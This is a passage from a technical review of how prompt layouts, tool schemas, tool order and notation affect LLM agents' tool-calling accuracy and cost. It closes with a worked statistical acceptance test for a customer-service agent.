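Even the 3-point gain is hard to interpret, because about half of it comes from two results on the retail part of τ²-bench, one with full merging and one with schema discovery. In both, the model under test also played the customer and served as a judge, so a change in how it performed either role could have affected the score.

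After training, the model passed 97% to 99% of simple checks that asked for a single operation under the benchmarks' schemas. It could write the calls, but it did not complete many more tasks than before. The simple checks alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

The gains carried over better within the simulation. In four domains absent from training, reinforcement learning kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% on schema discovery, while fine-tuning kept 43% and 67%.

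### Conflict or distance

Lin and colleagues' jump from zero to about 90% on unseen names is compatible with the finding that gains from training don't extend to new kinds of schema change, because the two tests require different things. In Sokoban, the names change but the rule stays the same: read four names in the prompt and use them. A model that meets schema discovery for the first time has to follow a new procedure, asking for a list of functions before it calls one. Most of the results fit this distinction, with large gains for new names under a familiar rule, smaller gains for new combinations and little gain for new procedures.

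The studies also agree about supervised fine-tuning more than their titles suggest. Lin and colleagues defend it and Hao and colleagues warn against it, but in both studies the failures followed training on a single format. Hao and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on several call formats, so their result doesn't show whether more varied training would have prevented the drop to zero.

None of the other experiments shows whether the gains reach unseen call syntax either. Lin and colleagues varied names and card values, Hejabi and colleagues varied templates, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues varied the type of question. The schema-bias study changed which tools and arguments a call contains, not the syntax around them. The Qwen Team varied call syntax but did not say whether its test template was in the training data. The claim that the gains reach unseen syntax therefore has the least evidence,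 though it is the most relevant to a developer whose model has to work in an unfamiliar scaffold.

Distance also does not explain one result in the schema-bias study. Fine-tuning on transactions alone raised success with full merging from 37% to 75% and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%, although the model had trained on neither. Fine-tuning on the original schema alone reached only 47% and 2%. Each figure averages two runs, but the differences are large, and they contradict the paper's claim that training improves success with a schema only if the training data includes it.

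A follow-up with reinforcement learning suggests a reason. After training on transactions alone, the model scored 49% with schema discovery when the training environment had rejected invalid calls, but 8% when the environment had carried them out anyway. Rejections may have taught the model to use the tools as the prompt defines them, which helps under many schemas. Each score comes from a single run.

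## Choosing and checking formats in a deployed system

Many developers cannot retrain the model they use, and even a model trained for robustness needs testing. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on many prompt templates and tested them on new kinds of task. Under every training method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. The models were small, and the templates changed wording as well as layout, but the gap is large enough that a developer should measure it.

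The work has five steps:

1. List every layout the system can produce, including the accidental ones.
2. Check the chat template for signs of a mismatch, such as missing tool calls.
3. Compare the candidate layouts on the system's own tasks.
4. Fix the choice, and keep the prompt, tool definitions, template and parser under one version number.
5. Repeat the test when the model, the provider or the tool list changes.

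For a hosted model, the list may be short. According to *Notation Matters*, providers' built-in function calling converts the tool definitions internally and returns calls only as JSON. A developer who wants Markdown definitions or XML calls has to put the definitions in the prompt and supply a parser. With built-in calling, the developer can still change the tools' names, descriptions and order, how the actions are divided among the tools, and the format of the final answer. Accidental layouts also belong on the list, such as the different order in which a tool server may return its tools after a restart.

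### How many queries a comparison needs

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* tested how little compute a developer needs to rank tool schemas for a given model. It ranked each model's schemas using a low-compute estimate, then compared that ranking with the one from all 2,748 tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

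Two of the estimates use no task queries. For one, the researchers wrote 36 simple instructions based on the tool definitions and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct calls. For the other, they had the model carry out the same instructions and counted how often it followed the schema's rules. The remaining estimates are scores on random samples of the real tasks.

| Evidence for each schema | Correlation with the full test | Pairs of schemas in the wrong order |
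|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct calls | 0.52 | 32% |
| Following 36 simple instructions | 0.57 | 30% |
| 36 task queries | 0.72 | 24% |
| 100 task queries | 0.81 | 19% |
| 800 task queries | 0.92 | 12% |

The last column is an estimate from the correlation ρ. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then

share of pairs in the wrong order = ½ − (1/π) × arcsin(2 × sin(πρ/6))

Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the wrong order.

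The simple instructions do worse than the same number of real queries because following a schema once is easier than following it throughout a task. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol on 97% of the simple instructions but completed only 28% of the tasks with it. Qwen2.5-32B failed nearly all the simple transaction instructions but completed 77% of the tasks.

Small samples also worked on the existing benchmarks, where 36 tasks gave an average correlation of 0.82. That average excludes benchmarks where the schema rankings from two random halves of the tasks differed too much, so a developer whose tasks give unstable rankings should expect a lower correlation.

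### What a correlation of 0.81 gets wrong

Five candidate schemas form ten pairs, and a correlation of 0.81 means that about two of those pairs will be in the wrong order, mostly pairs with similar scores. Suppose one schema is truly 3 points better than another and the model's results differ between them on 16% of queries. If both run on the same 100 queries, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16 / 100), or 4 points, so the worse schema will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time. A 41-point loss, like Qwen3-4B's when all of a domain's tools were merged into one, is too large to miss with 100 queries.

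The correlations are also averages over nine models, and they were lowest for the newest models, whose scores mostly differed by only a few points between schemas. The ranking is therefore least reliable where choosing the wrong schema makes the least difference. The figure for 800 queries is slightly inflated, because those queries make up 29% of the full test they are used to predict.

Ranking the schemas correctly also doesn't show that the best one is good enough. A score of 80% on 100 queries has a standard error of 4 points, so the true accuracy could be several points lower.

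A developer can therefore use 100 queries to eliminate schemas that trail the leader by more than 10 points, since these are very unlikely to be the best. Comparing the rest takes several hundred new queries. If the results still don't show which is best, the developer can choose the cheapest. The queries should come from the system's own logs, and each should have a known correct action.

A result for one model may not hold for a later version of that model. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on seven schemas, the correlation for the probability estimate fell to −0.35 on the two benchmarks where they could measure it. A developer who relied on the estimate would therefore have tended to pick the worse schemas.

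### Methods that make a model less sensitive

If the best layout is still fragile, a developer can try to reduce the model's sensitivity to format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for doing this on the same 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The formats differed in casing, separators, spacing and option labels. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples in the same format as the question.

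**Batch calibration** corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It takes the log-probability of each answer and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of questions:

score of answer y = log P(y | question) − average of log P(y | question) over the batch

Suppose a format makes the model favour "yes", so that "yes" has a typical probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30 (geometric means, to match averages of logarithms). On one question, the model gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40. The scores are log(0.60 / 0.70) = −0.15 for "yes" and log(0.40 / 0.30) = +0.29 for "no", so the corrected answer is "no".

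**Template ensembles** run each question in five formats and average the probabilities of each answer. **Sensitivity-aware decoding** runs the model on copies of the prompt with 15% of the tokens replaced by random ones, and lowers the scores of answers whose probability varies a lot between copies. The researchers also **fine-tuned** each model on examples in varied formats, which requires access to training.

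The table ranks the methods by how well their answers matched the correct ones, with 1 as the best. The ranking uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which does not reward a model for always giving the most common answer. For the last column, the researchers changed the data so that one answer was correct 90% of the time.

| Method | Extra cost | Average rank, original data | Average rank, uneven data |
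|---|---|---|---|
| Two solved examples (baseline) | A longer prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch calibration | Almost none, but needs probabilities | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template ensemble | Five runs per question | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Several runs per question | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Training and labelled examples | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On the original data, batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the spread for six. Template ensembles narrowed it for four but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning raised accuracy much more than the other methods, but it narrowed the spread for only one model and widened it for another.

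Batch calibration lost its advantage on the uneven data. If "yes" is correct 90% of the time, its high average probability is mostly justified, and subtracting it turns right answers into wrong ones. Batch calibration would cause the same problem in a fraud filter that flags one transaction in a hundred. Fine-tuning kept its rank on the uneven data, but when the researchers trained on a different dataset, accuracy fell below the baseline. Testing the fine-tuned models on new combinations of familiar separators and labels changed little, but the models had little robustness to lose because fine-tuning had hardly narrowed the spread.

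Seleznyov and colleagues also tried penalizing models for giving different answers when the format changed, but these models were less accurate and had a wider spread than with ordinary fine-tuning. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that this kind of penalty made some models' outputs more alike on the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks.

Adding solved examples to the prompt is often the easiest remedy to try. In the same study, four examples raised the average score of the untrained Qwen3-8B base model from 0.434 to 0.660, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. With the examples, the model scored 0.469 on its worst template, nearly as high as after the best multi-template training. Smaller models gained less, and the examples add tokens to every request.

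### Voting across formats

Batch calibration and template ensembles need the model's probabilities, which many providers don't supply. For closed models, Seleznyov and colleagues instead ran each question in several formats and took the most common answer. They tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks.

| Model | Average spread, one format at a time | Average spread with voting |
|---|---|---|
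| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Accuracy stayed about the same. The two small open models in this comparison had spreads of 16 and 19 points without voting, so the larger models were already much steadier. Some of the remaining spread may be chance. If the researchers again used ten formats and 1,000 examples per task, equally good formats would show a spread of 2 to 3 points when 10% to 16% of items flip between any two formats. On individual tasks, though, the spread reached 8 to 10 points.

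Both models are now old. Running five formats costs about five times as much as running one, so voting is most useful for rare decisions where a mistake would be serious. It can also work for tool calls if the program compares the proposed actions before running any of them, so that it doesn't, for example, issue the same refund five times.

How the program reads the answer can matter more than any of these methods. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was 16 points when the model wrote its answer and the scorer required an exact match, but 1.5 points when the scorer picked the most probable permitted answer. However, Hua and colleagues found large swings on science questions with the second kind of scoring, so a developer should test both.

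### Fixed or shuffled tool order

A fixed tool order makes failures easier to reproduce, but any position bias will keep favoring the same tools. Shuffling the tools spreads that bias among equivalent ones, but the same request can then succeed in one order and fail in another.

A fixed order is usually cheaper because providers can store their computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it in the next request (prompt caching). OpenAI requires the prompts to match up to the point where reuse ends, and it places the tool definitions near the front, before the developer's instructions and the conversation. Swapping two tools therefore prevents reuse of nearly everything after them. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that caching can cut delay by up to 80% and reduce the price of reused tokens to about a tenth of the usual price.

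In October 2025, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed prices of 1.25 times the normal rate for storing tokens for five minutes and 0.1 times the normal rate for reading them. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens of tool definitions and makes 20 model calls per conversation, each before the stored copy expires. The table gives the cost of the definitions alone, measured in normally priced tokens.

| Tool order | Cost over 20 calls |
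|---|---|
| Fixed, already stored by an earlier conversation | 20,000 |
| Fixed, not yet stored | 31,500 |
| Shuffled once per conversation | 31,500 |
| Shuffled before every call, without caching | 200,000 |

Shuffling before every call also prevents reuse of the conversation history, so the real difference is larger. Shuffling once per conversation removes most of this difference and still spreads the bias across users. A busy service could also rotate among five orders and store a copy of each. In either case, the service should log the order so that developers can reproduce failures.

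When only one tool is right for each request, a fixed order is the better default, as long as the developer has tested a few other orders. When several providers offer the same service, shuffling the tools once per conversation makes sense, as does the BiasBusters remedy of filtering the list and picking at random from the tools that remain.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends keeping tool order fixed by sorting tools by name and adding any tool loaded during a conversation to the end of the list. However, Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* warns that developers cannot control the order of tools within a set supplied through the Model Context Protocol.

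### What a format costs in tokens

Tool definitions can take up much of a prompt. *TSCG* (2026) puts them at 3,000 to 25,000 tokens per call. *K2-Horizon* reports that, across 771,000 training examples with tools, Markdown definitions used an average of 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, and XML definitions 15.2% fewer. *EffGen* (2026) reports a larger reduction for YAML, 32% to 38%, but its figures come from illustrative definitions rather than real traffic.

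For the agent with 10,000 tokens of definitions, Markdown would save 1,850 tokens per call at full price. With caching, the definitions cost a tenth as much on most calls, so Markdown would save the equivalent of only 185 full-price tokens. Caching therefore saves far more money than changing the notation, although shorter definitions also leave more room for the conversation.

A shorter format can still use more tokens over a whole task. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026), agents searched files that described a database. Files in TOON, a compact notation, were about 25% smaller, but the agents used 38% more tokens with them than with YAML, partly because the unfamiliar notation led them to make extra tool calls. They used 60% more tokens with Markdown than with YAML because Markdown's tables made each search result longer. The K2 Team's saving applies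 to tool definitions and may not carry over to other data.

Accuracy matters too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) divides each format's accuracy by its relative token cost. In one of its settings, prose instructions scored 87% and plain text 38%, while in another, plain text scored 87% and prose 67%. Plain text was the cheapest in both, so token counts alone would have led to a bad choice in the first. But dividing by cost treats a wrong answer as nothing worse than wasted tokens. A better comparison adds the price of mistakes:

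cost per task = token cost + error rate × cost of an error

In the 20-call conversation with a fixed order that is not yet stored, Markdown saves the equivalent of about 5,800 normal tokens, or 1.7 cents at $3 per million tokens. If each failed task costs a dollar of staff time to fix, a 1.7-point drop in accuracy cancels the saving. Detecting a drop that small would take more than 4,000 test items, assuming that 16% of them change between right and wrong when the format changes. A developer with a few hundred items can't show that Markdown is worth using unless errors cost little to fix.

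### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a company has chosen a layout for a customer-service agent with 12 tools and wants to know whether it can deploy the agent. It takes 400 requests from its logs that it didn't use to choose the layout, and records the correct actions for each. It runs the test in a simulated environment so that no customer receives a refund by mistake.

The variants are changes that could plausibly happen in this system. The company might reorder the tools, another team might edit the prompt's headings, and a new tool server might add a prefix such as `orders_` to each tool's name. The company also runs the chosen layout twice to measure how much results vary when the layout stays the same. The six runs need 2,400 attempts in total.

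It sets three thresholds before the test:

- The mean score over the five layouts must be at least 85%.
- The worst score must be at least 82%.
- No variant's flip rate against the chosen layout may exceed the repeat run's by more than 5 points.

The second threshold allows for sampling error. A layout that truly solves 85% of requests would score below 82% on 400 items only about 4% of the time. But a layout that truly solves 82% would pass about half the time. If the company needs strong evidence that every layout solves at least 85%, it should require a score of about 88%.

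| Layout | Items right | Score | Flips against the chosen layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen layout | 352 | 88.0% | – |
| Chosen layout, repeated | 350 | 87.5% | 20 (5.0%) |
| Tools in reverse order | 346 | 86.5% | 34 (8.5%) |
| Tools in random order | 350 | 87.5% | 30 (7.5%) |
| Different headings and separators | 353 | 88.3% | 27 (6.8%) |
| Prefixed tool names | 322 | 80.5% | 46 (11.5%) |

The mean without the repeat run is 86.2%, which passes. The prefixed names fail the other two thresholds. Their flip rate is 6.5 points above the repeat run's, which is only slightly over the limit and could be chance. The fall in score is much less likely to be chance. Of the 46 items that flipped, 38 went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, so McNemar's test gives χ² = (38 − 8)² / 46 = 19.6. The p-value is about 0.00001, and picking the worst of four variants can't explain a value that small.

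The company should read the failed outputs before changing anything, because the right response depends on the cause.

| What the outputs show | What to do first |
|---|---|
| Correct actions marked wrong | Correct the scorer and score the saved outputs again |
| Missing or unreadable calls | Check the template and parser, then rerun the tasks |
| Valid calls that break the schema's procedure | Add a sentence to the prompt that explains the procedure |
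| Good reasoning but a wrong formatted answer | Try two-pass generation |
| Wrong choices between similar tools | Make the descriptions more specific, then test several orders |
| No clear pattern | Keep that layout out of the system, or try another model |

In 27 of the 38 new failures, the model called a tool by its old name, which lacks the prefix. The company changes the program to accept both names, since no two tools share an old name. Accepting invalid calls lowered one model's score in the schema-bias study, so the company needs to test this repair too. It uses 400 new requests because it found the fault using the first set.

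This time, the model gets 349 right with the chosen layout and 345 with the prefixed names, with 28 flips between them, a rate of 7%. Another repeat run again gives a flip rate of 5%. The other three variants also stay within the limits, so the company accepts the layout and records the model version, provider, tool list and results.

After that, it runs 100 of the requests in the chosen layout every week, in case the provider changes the service without notice. If 5% of items flip between identical runs, a change in score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall of 7 points or more is a good reason to repeat the full test.
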